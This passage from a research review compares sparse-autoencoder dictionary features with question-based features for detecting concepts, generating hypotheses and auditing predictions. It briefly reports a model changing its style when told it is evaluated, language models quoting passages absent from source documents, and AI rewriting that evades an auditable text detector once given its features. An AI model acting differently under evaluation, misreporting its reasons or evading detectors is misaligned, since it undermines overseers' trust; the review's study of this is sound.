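where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The best conceivable classifier that uses z therefore can't beat the best conceivable classifier that uses x.

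However, the theorem allows the two sides to be equal. In the earlier example, the activation (3, 4.5) produced the feature values (0, 1.5, 5.4) before the top-k rule removed the second. The two non-zero values give the equations x₂ − x₁ = 1.5 and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 5.4, whose only solution is (3, 4.5). The feature values therefore determine the activation exactly, even though the decoder would reconstruct it poorly, as (3.24, 5.82). The detection tests used feature values, not reconstructions, so reconstruction error is only a rough guide to how much information was lost in those tests. The top-k rule with k = 1 loses information because the activation (4.2, 3.6) also becomes (0, 0, 5.4), so no classifier could tell the two activations apart.

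The theorem also has little bearing on a simple probe trained on limited data. In the earlier example with time and dialogue, a linear probe on the activations is only 75 per cent accurate at telling whether a text has exactly one of the two. A dictionary with one feature for time alone, one for dialogue alone and one for both together rebuilds every activation exactly, with at most one feature active, and a linear probe on its feature values gets every answer right. The dictionary adds no information, but it puts what is already in the activations into a form that a linear probe can use.

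The results in *AxBench* also suggest that lost information is not the main cause. Choosing different features from the same dictionaries raised the average score from 0.695 to 0.917. Lost information may explain some of the remaining gap of 0.023, but so may the limit of one feature per concept.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* describes a training method that makes linear predictions from the reconstruction agree more closely with predictions from the original activation. On GPT-2, this reduced the disagreement by about 11 per cent with almost no change in reconstruction error, so two dictionaries with nearly equal error can differ in how well they preserve predictions. But on a Pythia model, probes using five selected features on the 113 tasks scored 0.004 lower than with ordinary training. Preserving information doesn't by itself gather it into a few features, and someone looking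 for a single "living room" feature needs it gathered that way.

Peng and colleagues' distinction between known and unknown concepts is therefore more convincing than their explanation for it. When a concept is known, a researcher can train a probe to find it. Dictionary learning divides up the activations without a specified target concept, and may spread that concept over several features or tie it to one language.

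### Searching for texts by their properties

Jiang and colleagues report that dictionaries do well on a task in which the concept is known. A user describes a property, such as a hedging tone or a style of reasoning, and the system ranks a collection of 10,000 texts by how likely they are to have it. They built six of these collections, including chatbot replies, reasoning traces, biology abstracts and short stories, with 30 to 50 queries for each. A language model judged which texts were relevant.

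Their system compares the query with the feature labels, and a language model can then reorder the best matches. The system scores each text by a weighted sum of the matching features' values. They compared it mainly with ordinary text embeddings, in some cases using a language model to expand the query into several phrases. They measured performance by mean average precision, which is higher when relevant texts are near the top of the ranking. For example, if the only two relevant texts come first and fourth, the score for that query is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

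Dictionary features generally matched or beat every rival, and combining them with the best rival worked better than using either alone. The query "model stuck in repetitive loop" shows why. An ordinary embedding returned a text about such loops, a complaint that a memory was becoming corrupted, while the dictionary returned a text that repeated the same few French words. Ordinary embeddings place texts on similar subjects close together, so they favor texts that discuss a property over texts that have it.

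This result is compatible with the earlier failures because the system was compared with different methods. None of them was a probe trained for each property, and the language model that could have judged every text directly was used to supply the correct answers instead. The system also used several features per query, which makes one bad label less harmful, but labels still mattered. When Jiang and colleagues relabelled all the features using web text and chatbot conversations, retrieval improved on collections that resembled those texts.

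This setting suits dictionaries because the system computes the feature values once, and a new query then needs neither labelled examples nor another pass through the texts. A language model would have to read all 10,000 texts again to answer a new question directly.

### Better selection, lower cost and real data

Some researchers reply that the negative results reflect poor feature selection. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They took a feature to predict a tag for a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, and they chose the share that worked best. Steering a model towards a concept with features selected this way worked nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting.

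This is only indirect support for dictionaries as detectors. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag, so they tested concepts that the dictionary represented well. A user who needs one particular concept can't choose it for how well the dictionary represents it. Success at steering may not carry over to detection either. In *AxBench*, choosing features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157 out of 2.

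Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* provides stronger counterevidence. It describes a commercial detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the detector in 2025 on invented messages, to avoid using customers' private details, and tested it on real ones. A dictionary probe found more of the private details in the real messages than probes on the activations did, including probes designed to combine information across tokens. The dictionary probe had no more information than the others, so this is also evidence against the idea that dictionaries must detect worse because they hold less information.

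Goodfire suggests several reasons why this result differs from earlier ones. The change from invented to real messages may have been larger than the changes in other tests, and much of the text was in Japanese. The task was to mark individual tokens rather than classify whole texts. Goodfire's dictionary also had only eight features per activation dimension, where most earlier ones had 32, which may have reduced feature splitting. The best dictionary probe and the best activation probe used different classifiers, but Goodfire also tested an activation probe with the same kind of classifier as the dictionary probe.

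The dictionary probe cost a tenth as much as asking GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as asking Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. Most of this saving comes from using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and any probe on that model shares it. An even smaller fine-tuned model found as many of the details exactly, and more of them when partial matches counted. The dictionary itself can remove the need for labelled examples if a user picks a feature by its label alone, but that procedure scored 0.695 in *AxBench*.

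Researchers still used the 113 tasks in 2026, mainly to compare dictionaries with one another. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a new kind of sparse coding whose features are more consistent across training runs. With one or five features per task, this method performs close to the strongest sparse autoencoders. Such small differences are hard to interpret, since even the partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues built did almost as well as fully trained ones at this kind of test. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in the newer ones.

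Direct questions have probably gained more from recent progress, because they improve with the model that answers them. In Goodfire's test, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 51 per cent when asked directly, while the probe on its activations scored 96 per cent. The larger models did about as well as the probe. The language model in *AxBench* dates from January 2025 or earlier, so a current one would probably beat the dictionary features by a wider margin.

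## Which is better at finding concepts nobody thought to ask about?

A list of questions can reveal only the properties that a person or language model included in it. Suppose an editor wants to know what makes people click on headlines and asks whether each one is negative, names a celebrity or contains a number. If the property that matters is embarrassment, the answers won't reveal it.

Dictionary learning finds its features before anyone chooses an outcome to explain, so a feature for embarrassment could already be among them. Peng and colleagues, who distinguish known from unknown concepts, think sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding unknown ones. The same five researchers also developed the method that provides much of their evidence.

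### From features to hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called HypotheSAEs. It starts with a collection of texts, each with a known outcome, such as whether a headline got more clicks than an alternative.

The first step is to compute an ordinary embedding of each text, a list of 1,536 numbers, and train a small top-k autoencoder on these embeddings without using the outcomes. About a thousand features are enough because the dictionary only has to describe one kind of text.

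The second step is a regression that predicts the outcome from the feature values. It uses the lasso, a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until the desired number of features remains, for example 20.

In the third step, GPT-4o reads ten texts on which a selected feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and names a concept that only the first ten contain. It does this three times, and GPT-4o-mini then tests each label on 200 texts. The researchers keep the label that best separates texts with high activity from those with low activity. One feature, labeled "mentions being surprised or shocked", was active on a headline about a dog rescue that ended in "A Big Surprise" and on another about a girl who stunned people. The hypothesis is that such headlines get more clicks.

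From here on, the researchers use the label instead of the feature, so the dictionary has in effect supplied a question. GPT-4o-mini answers it by judging whether each new text contains the concept, and the researchers check whether its answers predict the outcome.

Movva and colleagues also prove a result about when this replacement is safe. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 when the text contains the concept in the label, and let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1. The *separation* of Z is

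S(Z) = | E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] |

and S(Ẑ) has the same form. Then

| S(Ẑ) − S(Z) | ≤ (1 − m) / min( P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0) )

Here m is the smaller of two shares: how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the feature is active.

Suppose a feature is active on 10 per cent of headlines, and these win 65 per cent of their tests while the others win 50 per cent, a separation of 0.15. If the concept is also present in 10 per cent of headlines and both shares are 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, so the label's separation is at least 0.09. If both shares are 0.84, the right-hand side is 0.18, which is larger than the feature's separation, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The labels in their experiments had an average F1 score of 0.84, and most separations for headlines were between 0.08 and 0.16. The theorem therefore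 explains why accurate labels matter, but only the test on new texts can show that a particular hypothesis holds.

### Questions written from directions

The question-based method that comes closest to dictionary learning here is NLParam, from *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It uses *predicates* such as "is sports-related", which are true or false of a text and so amount to yes/no questions. It also searches for good questions, a step that Benara and colleagues had replaced with prompting.

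NLParam first replaces each predicate with a direction in the space of text embeddings. Instead of a yes-or-no answer, each text gets the dot product of its embedding with that direction. The dot product changes smoothly, so gradient descent can find the directions that best fit the data. A language model then sees sample texts sorted by their dot products and proposes predicates that explain the order. The method keeps the five predicates whose answers best match the dot products, and picks the one that most improves the fit. It then repeatedly removes the least useful predicate, finds a new direction to replace it, and finds a predicate for that direction in the same way.

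To test this, Zhong and colleagues used five collections of texts that people had sorted by topic, including news articles and bills before the US Congress. The method had to recover the topics without seeing them. Its average F1 score was 0.64, compared with 0.27 when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote predicates directly from sample texts. A version that chose proposals at random instead of using the directions scored 0.56. Most of the improvement over prompting therefore seems to come from testing proposals on the data and replacing the weak ones.

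Zhong and colleagues also applied their method to votes in which people compared replies from two language models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus. They found that people preferred Llama's replies to open-ended questions and Claude's replies to questions that were technical or contained code. The maintainers of the voting platform had reached the same conclusion by hand. Questions can therefore come from data rather than from anyone's prior ideas, as the contrastive questions of Sun and colleagues also showed. But Zhong and colleagues say that their method is slow, because it has to answer every candidate question for every text, and that some of its predicates are redundant.

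NLParam and HypotheSAEs both find a direction first and name it afterwards, so they are more alike than the contrast between questions and dictionaries suggests. NLParam fits its directions to the problem at hand, whereas a dictionary's directions are trained to reconstruct the embeddings, regardless of the outcome being studied.

### Twenty hypotheses from each method

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with NLParam, HypoGeniC and BERTopic. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to propose hypotheses, then generates new ones from the examples that the current hypotheses get wrong. BERTopic groups text embeddings into topics, which a language model then names.

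One set of tests had known answers. The researchers gave a Wikipedia article a positive label if it belonged to any of five common topics, such as *The Simpsons*, and each method had to work out what the five were. They repeated this with 15 topics, and then with bills, using five topics. The other tests used real outcomes: which of two headlines for the same article won more clicks on the website Upworthy, how many stars a Yelp reviewer gave a restaurant, and which party a speaker in Congress belonged to. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per collection. The researchers then put all 20 into one regression on new texts and counted those that were statistically significant at a strict threshold of 0.0025. Near-duplicate hypotheses tend to fail this test because the regression splits their effect between them.

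| Method | F1, Wikipedia (5 topics) | F1, Wikipedia (15) | F1, bills (5) | Significant, headlines | Significant, reviews | Significant, speeches | Cost, speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

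HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, while the best rival produced 24. The methods differed much less in how well their hypotheses predicted the outcome. For speeches, the AUROC was 0.70 for HypotheSAEs and 0.68 for HypoGeniC. For reviews, HypoGeniC explained 78 per cent of the variance and HypotheSAEs explained 76 per cent. But one of HypoGeniC's most predictive hypotheses was that the review expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience, which nearly restates the rating. The hypotheses from HypotheSAEs mentioned food poisoning, rude staff and dishonest business practices.

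Movva and colleagues report that three researchers in computational science also rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches. By majority vote, 24 of the dictionary's 30 hypotheses were helpful, 29 were interpretable, and 23 were both. BERTopic, the next best method, had seven that were both.

The comparison was not entirely even. HypoGeniC proposed its hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, its default, while the other methods used the stronger GPT-4o. NLParam and HypoGeniC also learned from at most 20,000 texts, because their cost grows with the number of texts. Running either on all 200,000 reviews would have cost more than $500 and taken 78 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs. Even so, 20,000 is far more texts than either method used in its original paper.

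The tests with known topics were especially hard for NLParam. Its network learned to predict a single label that covered all five topics, so keeping them apart would have done little to improve its predictions. The dictionary had already separated the topics before the label was used. This is an advantage when an outcome has several unrelated causes, but the large gap in those columns doesn't mean that NLParam is generally bad at finding topics. When Zhong and colleagues used it earlier to sort texts by topic, it scored 0.51 on Wikipedia articles and 0.45 on bills.

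To measure what the autoencoder contributes, Movva and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of the procedure. They instead selected and named dimensions of the raw embeddings, principal components, or the hidden units of a small network trained to predict the outcome. The best of these versions produced 30 significant hypotheses, more than any rival method. HypotheSAEs produced 21 more than NLParam, of which about 15 depend on the autoencoder and the rest on other parts of the procedure. The autoencoder's features were also easier to name, with an average label F1 score of 0.84, against at most 0.64 for the other versions.

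Some hypotheses were new even for well-studied collections. Economists had already compiled 300 short phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches, and counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised this to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant after controlling for the phrases. For example, the phrase "oil companies" is listed as a sign of a Democrat, but it doesn't show whether the speaker approves of them. The corresponding hypothesis is that the speaker criticises oil companies.

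For headlines, the dictionary linked more clicks to embarrassment, surprise and photographs, and fewer to environmental issues and questions addressed to the reader. Earlier research had found that negative words attract clicks. The dictionary's hypotheses are about more specific kinds of negative content, such as discomfort and offensive behaviour.

### Differences between collections

Jiang and colleagues used a large general-purpose dictionary to find how one collection of texts differs from another. The dictionary had 65,536 features from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, of which 61,521 had labels. For each feature, they calculated the share of documents in each collection where it was active and subtracted one share from the other. They relabelled the 200 features with the largest differences, then had a language model condense these into at most ten hypotheses.

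In the rival procedure, a language model compared each collection's replies to the same prompt and listed the differences. Either the model then summarised these differences or a clustering algorithm grouped them, producing at most ten hypotheses.

Another language model judged whether each reply had each proposed property, so the final figures depend on the text of the replies and not on feature activity. According to this judge, Grok-4 offered further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which did so most often among the nine other models. LLaVA-Next, a version of Vicuna trained to handle images, inserted stray words such as "nobody" into 8.6 per cent more of its replies than Vicuna did. When told in the prompt that it was being evaluated, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave formal definitions in an academic tone 18 points more often in its answers to coding problems.

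On average, the dictionary's hypotheses described larger verified differences than those of either language-model procedure. In comparisons of one model's replies with those of nine others, more of the dictionary's hypotheses passed the judge's check, and together they covered more of what was distinctive about that model. In comparisons of only two collections, the pass rates were similar, and the dictionary's coverage was similar or slightly worse.

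The token savings follow the same pattern. Comparing one model with nine others took 3.5 million tokens with the dictionary and 25 to 28 million with language models alone, because the dictionary processes each reply once and can reuse the result. When comparing two collections, the language-model procedures used about twice as many tokens as the dictionary. The price of a token depends on the model, and these figures exclude training the dictionary, which Goodfire had already built.

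The measure may also favour the dictionary. The dictionary's hypotheses were usually about narrow behaviours, such as asking a clarifying question, while the language models named broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning. A judge can easily see whether a reply asks a question but may struggle to tell whether its reasoning is flawed. Someone choosing between two models could still care more about a small or uncertain difference in reasoning than about a larger, clearer difference in how often they ask questions.

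In a simpler test with known answers, direct prompting did about as well as the dictionary or better. The researchers compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from others, and chatbot replies with versions rewritten in another tone. GPT-5 read both collections and described the main difference in a sentence. On a scale where 1 means the description matches the true difference, GPT-5 scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones, while the dictionary scored 0.75 and 0.80. The dictionary's scores came from its top five features, so it had more chances to include the right answer. There seems to be little need for a dictionary when one large difference separates two collections.

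### Planted correlations

A harder problem is to find two properties that tend to occur together when nobody has named either. Jiang and colleagues measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[ p(i, j) / ( p(i) p(j) ) ] / ( −ln p(i, j) )

Here p(i) is the share of texts in which feature i is active, and p(i, j) is the share in which features i and j are both active. The NPMI is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always occur together. Suppose that four of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, eight are full of emojis, and all four Croatian texts are among the eight. The numerator is ln(0.004/0.000032), or 4.83, and the denominator is 5.52, so the NPMI is 0.87. A correlation can therefore have a high NPMI even if it involves very few texts.

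Many high-scoring pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues removed these by keeping only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

They then mixed 10 artificial texts into 990 texts from the Pile, a large collection used to train language models. The artificial texts included Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative views on economics in an academic tone. The dictionary method recovered these correlations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts and could name up to ten correlations found them only some of the time. When the researchers shuffled the texts, it sometimes missed correlations it had found before, even with the randomness in its output turned off.

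The two methods faced slightly different tasks, however. With 65,536 features there are about two billion possible pairs, and someone has to decide which of those left after filtering are interesting. The researchers already knew what they had planted, whereas the language model had to put the right pairs in its top ten.

Their search of real training data is more persuasive. In 10,000 examples used to train the chatbot Tulu-3, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the replies. Many replies to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which the language-model procedure had not found. Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase. Problems with several parts and a named character triggered it most, even in some coding tasks. A list of questions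 written in advance would be very unlikely to include one about this.

### Unexpected steps in a model's computation

These discoveries all concern texts, but Peng and colleagues also point to work by Jack Lindsey and others in 2025, which used methods closely related to sparse autoencoders to find what a language model represents while it completes a task. In one case, the model continued a poem whose first line ended with "grab it". It ended the second line with "rabbit", and before it began that line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

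In another case, the model added 36 and 59. One feature represented a last digit of 5, another represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50, and the two combined to give 95. A probe could test for either step, but someone would first have to guess that the model adds this way.

### What each method misses

Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable features do less harm in discovery than in detection. Once researchers have used a feature to identify a possible concept, they can ignore the feature and have a language model look for that concept in the texts. If the feature's label was wrong, this check will usually show it.

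This protects against false discoveries but not missed ones. For example, the feature for things in Italy had a label about researchers and scientific authors. If Italy predicted an outcome, a search might select this feature, test the concept in its label instead of Italy, and discard the feature.

A concept can also be missing from the dictionary. The number of features limits how many concepts it can hold, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) reports that the code for HypotheSAEs recommends only about 64 features for 1,000 texts and 1,024 for 100,000. A dictionary for a small collection therefore has far fewer dimensions than QA-Emb, which uses 674 questions. A large general dictionary has room for more concepts, but which ones it contains depends on its training data. Jiang and colleagues' dictionary,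 for example, was trained on chatbot conversations. Any dictionary is also limited to what the reader model's activations contain.

People can create blind spots too. About 4,000 features in Jiang and colleagues' dictionary had no label, and they suggest this is because Goodfire removed many features related to harmful content. Someone who used the labels to search a chatbot's replies for undesirable behaviour could miss the behaviour they were looking for. Absorption also creates gaps, which are harder to notice.

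Language models that write hypotheses directly usually see only a small sample of the texts, so they can miss a rare pattern. Their proposals also overlap. But they can describe a quality that no single feature represents.

### A newer test with stronger proposers

Xu and colleagues compared dictionary selection with direct prompting on summaries of bills before Congress. They built pairs of collections with known differences in three areas of social policy. In health, for example, one collection had bills on mental health and the other had bills on the drug industry. Each method had to find these differences among similar ones in other policy areas. In a harder version, social policy made up only 20 per cent of the first collection. In a separate test, the differences before 2011 were reversed afterwards, so they cancelled out overall.

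These are the F1 scores:

| Method | Balanced | Social policy rare | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, ordinary lasso | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Prompting | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Prompting, with the policy area or period marked | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Labels from randomly grouped texts | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Dictionary, best adjusted selection | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The ordinary dictionary method clearly beat prompting when the relevant texts were rare. But in the two harder tests it did no better than a language model describing randomly grouped texts, a baseline that can find some of the right topics by luck. The lasso selects features that separate the collections as a whole, so when social policy is much more common in one collection, that difference can hide finer differences within each policy area.

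The adjusted methods correct for this. One subtracts each policy area's average from the feature values and the outcomes, so that only differences within an area remain, and gives rare areas more weight. The other handles differences that reverse by letting a feature's weight change between periods. Both require the researcher to specify in advance which grouping matters, so the search for unknown concepts still depends on a concept the researcher already has.

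Xu and colleagues also tried the first adjustment on transcripts of maths lessons, to find what distinguishes teachers who are good at correcting pupils' mistakes. The ordinary method produced hypotheses about handing out materials and keeping order. Adjusting for classroom management produced new hypotheses, including one about pupils explaining ideas to each other. Experts rated the helpfulness of hypotheses from these transcripts and a set of congressional speeches. The hypotheses that only the adjusted method found averaged 3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for those that only the ordinary method found. Each average covers just five hypotheses.

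A stronger proposing model did not close the gap. Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, and varied the number of sample texts from 25 to 100 per collection. Neither change consistently improved direct prompting. But each collection had 1,200 or 1,500 summaries, depending on the test, so the model never saw most of them. It also could not test its proposals and try again. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, testing and replacing proposals had roughly doubled the score of a much weaker model. A current model that could read every text and test its own hypotheses would compete better with dictionary learning than any alternative in these comparisons.

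## Which is easier to audit?

Suppose a university uses a list of named numbers to decide which essays a language model probably wrote, and a student contests the result. An outsider checking the system needs to know what each number measures, whether it is right for this essay, and whether the list omits anything important. They also need to know whether a second run would give the same result, and whether a person can read enough of the list to follow the decision.

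Anyone can read the question that defines a question feature, so the harder part to audit is the feature's value, which depends on the model that answers. A dictionary feature's value is computed by fixed arithmetic, but its meaning is a guess that someone has to test.

### Checking a single entry

An auditor can check a question feature by reading the text and answering the question, without access to any model. Oda and colleagues give an example in which their predictor, given the search query "what level is blood pressure too low", answered yes to "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?" Many people would say no, but they can't see why the predictor said yes. A disagreement also doesn't always mean an error, since people often disagree with each other about such questions.

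An auditor can't check every entry this way and has to take a sample. Only about 12 per cent of answers in Sun and colleagues' data were yes, so 200 random entries would include about 24 of the 1s that a reader relies on. Sampling the 1s separately makes more sense.

To check a dictionary feature's value, the auditor runs the text through the same reader model and dictionary again. The result should match except for rounding. A match confirms the value, but it isn't evidence that the feature's label is accurate.

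### Testing eleven thousand names

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) tested feature labels in a system that predicts how a clinical trial will turn out, for example whether it will finish or stop early, from its protocol, the plan registered before it starts. A dictionary splits the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into 65,536 features. Shen took the 11,082 that were active on a suitable number of passages about who may take part in a trial. For each feature, one language model received six passages on which it was active and six on which it was not, and proposed two names. A second model received only the names and twelve new passages, half of which activated the feature, and had to pick out the ones that did.

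A name passed if its Matthews correlation was at least 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With twelve passages, this threshold allows one error, or two of the same kind. Only 1,772 features, or 16 per cent, had a name that passed. Of these names, 181 had no errors, 587 had one and 1,004 had two.

A mediocre name has a fair chance of passing the test. If the second model's answer for each passage were a coin toss, a name would pass about 1 per cent of the time. If the model answered correctly three times in four, the name would pass about 26 per cent of the time. Shen kept the better of two names, which raises the chance that at least one such name passes to about 46 per cent if their errors are independent. Some of the 1,772 names probably passed by luck.

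A stricter test supports this suspicion. Shen fitted a regression to predict whether trials would be completed, and it selected 162 of the features with verified names. Shen then had these features renamed, using separate protocols to write, choose and score the new names. Only 46 per cent passed, although all 162 had passed the first test under their earlier names.

The same procedure gave a pass rate of 25 per cent for neurons and 20 per cent for a dictionary of random directions. When the test included passages on which a feature was only weakly active, the rates were 25 per cent for dictionary features, 7 for neurons and 4 for random directions. These gaps probably overstate the dictionary's advantage, because Shen had selected the dictionary features from those already known to be nameable, while the neurons and random directions had not been screened this way.

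A comparison with expert annotations avoids this problem. Experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy and allergy, in the eligibility criteria of 1,000 trials in a collection called Chia. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single feature on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. Dictionary features detected 58 attributes with an F1 score above 0.5, random directions detected 19, and neurons detected 5. The random dictionary was as large as the trained one, so size can't explain the gap between them. Size may partly explain the neurons' lower count, since there were only 4,096 to choose from.

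The result also shows that a dictionary can lack good features for many attributes. For 109 of the 167 attributes, no single feature reached even 0.5. An auditor who uses questions could ask about each attribute directly, but would then have to check the answers.

### Following a decision

Shen's regression uses only whether each concept is present, so each concept that is present multiplies the odds of early termination by a fixed factor. The explanation lists the five concepts with the largest effects, each with the passage on which it is most active, and gives one combined factor for the rest.

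For one rectal cancer trial, the five listed factors are 1.25, 1.25, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78, and the other 30 concepts together contribute a factor of 1.92. The product of all of these is 1.06, which means a 52 per cent chance of termination. The five listed factors alone multiply to 0.55, or a 36 per cent chance, so someone who read only those five would think the system had predicted completion. On this task, the five listed concepts carry 38 per cent of the total weight on average.

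One of the five is named "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites", and the passage given for it is "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity". The arithmetic is exact and the quotation is accurate, but the name doesn't fit the passage. A reader can notice the mismatch only because the explanation includes the passage.

This readable version is also less accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 64.8 per cent, compared with 69.3 per cent for a version that adds how strongly and how often each feature is active. In the more accurate version, the five largest contributions make up only 2 to 3 per cent of a prediction, so a short explanation would leave out almost everything that contributes to it.

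Shen also tested whether the cited passages matter to the prediction by comparing the effect of deleting them with that of deleting random passages. For trial completion, deleting the cited passages changed the regression's prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random ones. The ratio was 1.4 for deepseek-v4-flash and 1.2 for GPT-5.6-terra, two language models that made their own predictions and quoted passages in support. For 37 per cent of protocols, deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability after its quoted passages were deleted, partly because it used only 14 different probabilities. Between 16 and 19 per cent of the models' quotations did not appear in the protocols.

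The regression had no such advantage in estimating how many people a trial would enrol, where all three ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9. Shen did not test a regression on question features, whose arithmetic would be just as exact. The results therefore favour a simple, explicit calculation over a language model's account of its own reasons, but they provide little evidence about whether dictionary or question features are easier to audit.

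### A detector of AI-written text

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector that could be used in cases like the student's. They split the activations of Gemma 2 2B at four layers into dictionary features and had a language model label each feature. They scored each label by having a model use it to estimate how strongly the feature was active in each of 50 documents. They kept only features whose estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the true strengths, then fitted a logistic regression to those features.

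One version used dictionaries trained further on the kind of text the detector would see. On a test set unlike the training data, it had an F1 score of 92.2 per cent both with and without the poorly labelled features. An ordinary detector, made by fine-tuning Gemma, scored 75.2, and one based on grammar and punctuation scored 72.0. With the dictionaries as originally published, however, removing the poorly labelled features lowered the score from 88.9 to 80.9. On texts like the training data, the fine-tuned detector scored 98.0 and the readable version scored 91.0.

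The labels were most useful for showing that something was probably wrong with a dataset. Dugan and colleagues trained detectors to recognise AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers. All the detectors were almost perfect, so the researchers suspected an artificial clue in the data. One of the strongest signs of a review by GPT-4o was a feature labelled "double colons following bolded markdown section headers", which was active in 54,293 AI-written reviews and 11 human ones. For Llama, a feature for an opening square bracket in a list was active in 22,541 AI-written reviews and 7 human ones. Cues like these may reflect how the reviews were produced or stored, and could fail on other datasets.

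Dugan and colleagues don't think a detector should ignore every formatting cue, because some may appear consistently in AI-written text. With the labels, whoever runs the detector can decide whether to use each cue.

Dugan and colleagues also checked whether the labelled properties influenced the detector as expected. For each feature, a language model rewrote documents to remove only the labelled property. They then compared the change in the detector's score with the importance they had calculated for that feature. Across versions, the rank correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81 for peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for general texts. On general texts, removing the property moved the score in the expected direction for 60 to 81 per cent of features, when chance would give about half. Some of the mismatch comes from the rewriting, which also changed other features. Even so, a student told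 that a certain phrase counted against them would have reason to doubt it.

Many labels were too broad. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn labels into exact search patterns. About half of the patterns matched their features almost perfectly, while the others matched more text than the features did. For example, a feature might respond to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label "Tom" will still get a perfect score.

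An auditable detector is also easier to fool. When Dugan and colleagues asked a language model to make AI-written documents sound more human, at most 8.7 per cent of them passed as human. When they gave the model the list of active features and had it rewrite each document three times, between 60 and 100 per cent passed. An institution might therefore show the features to an auditor but not publish them.

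### How much a person has to read

For question features, Sun and colleagues measure how much someone has to read to see why two texts count as similar. Their measure, which they call *cognitive load*, is the number of questions answered yes for both texts:

load(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ

In an example with five questions, one text has the answers u = [1, 1, 0, 1, 0] and another has v = [1, 0, 0, 1, 1]. Both texts have a yes only on the first and fourth questions, so the reading load is 2.

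On standard sets of sentence pairs, the average load was 1,467 for questions in the style of QA-Emb and 449 for Sun and colleagues' contrastive questions. At five seconds a question, a reader would need about two hours to check one pair with the first list and 37 minutes with the second. A vector that only recorded which words and word pieces a text contains had a load of 6, but its similarity score was 56.2, compared with 77.6 for the contrastive questions. A low load is therefore not enough by itself, since a list whose answers were all no would have a load of zero.

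The load also leaves out the questions whose answers differ between the two texts. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is the number of shared yes answers divided by the square root of the product of each vector's total yes answers. In the example this is 2/√(3 × 3), or 0.67. To see why it is not 1, a reader also needs the second and fifth questions.

Oda and colleagues reduce the load by linking specific questions to more general ones. The computer still compares the specific answers, so performance doesn't change, but a person reads only the general questions. In their example, the query about blood pressure and a passage that answers it share four yes answers. The questions about coursework and about the intent to explain a concept merge into "Is the article concerned with enhancing understanding or skills?" The other two also merge, so the load falls from four questions to two.

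Linking reduces the load most for the most detailed questions and when a low probability counts as a yes, but the links are imperfect. Oda and colleagues counted questions but did not measure whether people understood the comparison better or faster. They say a fuller human evaluation is still needed.

### Whether the names help people

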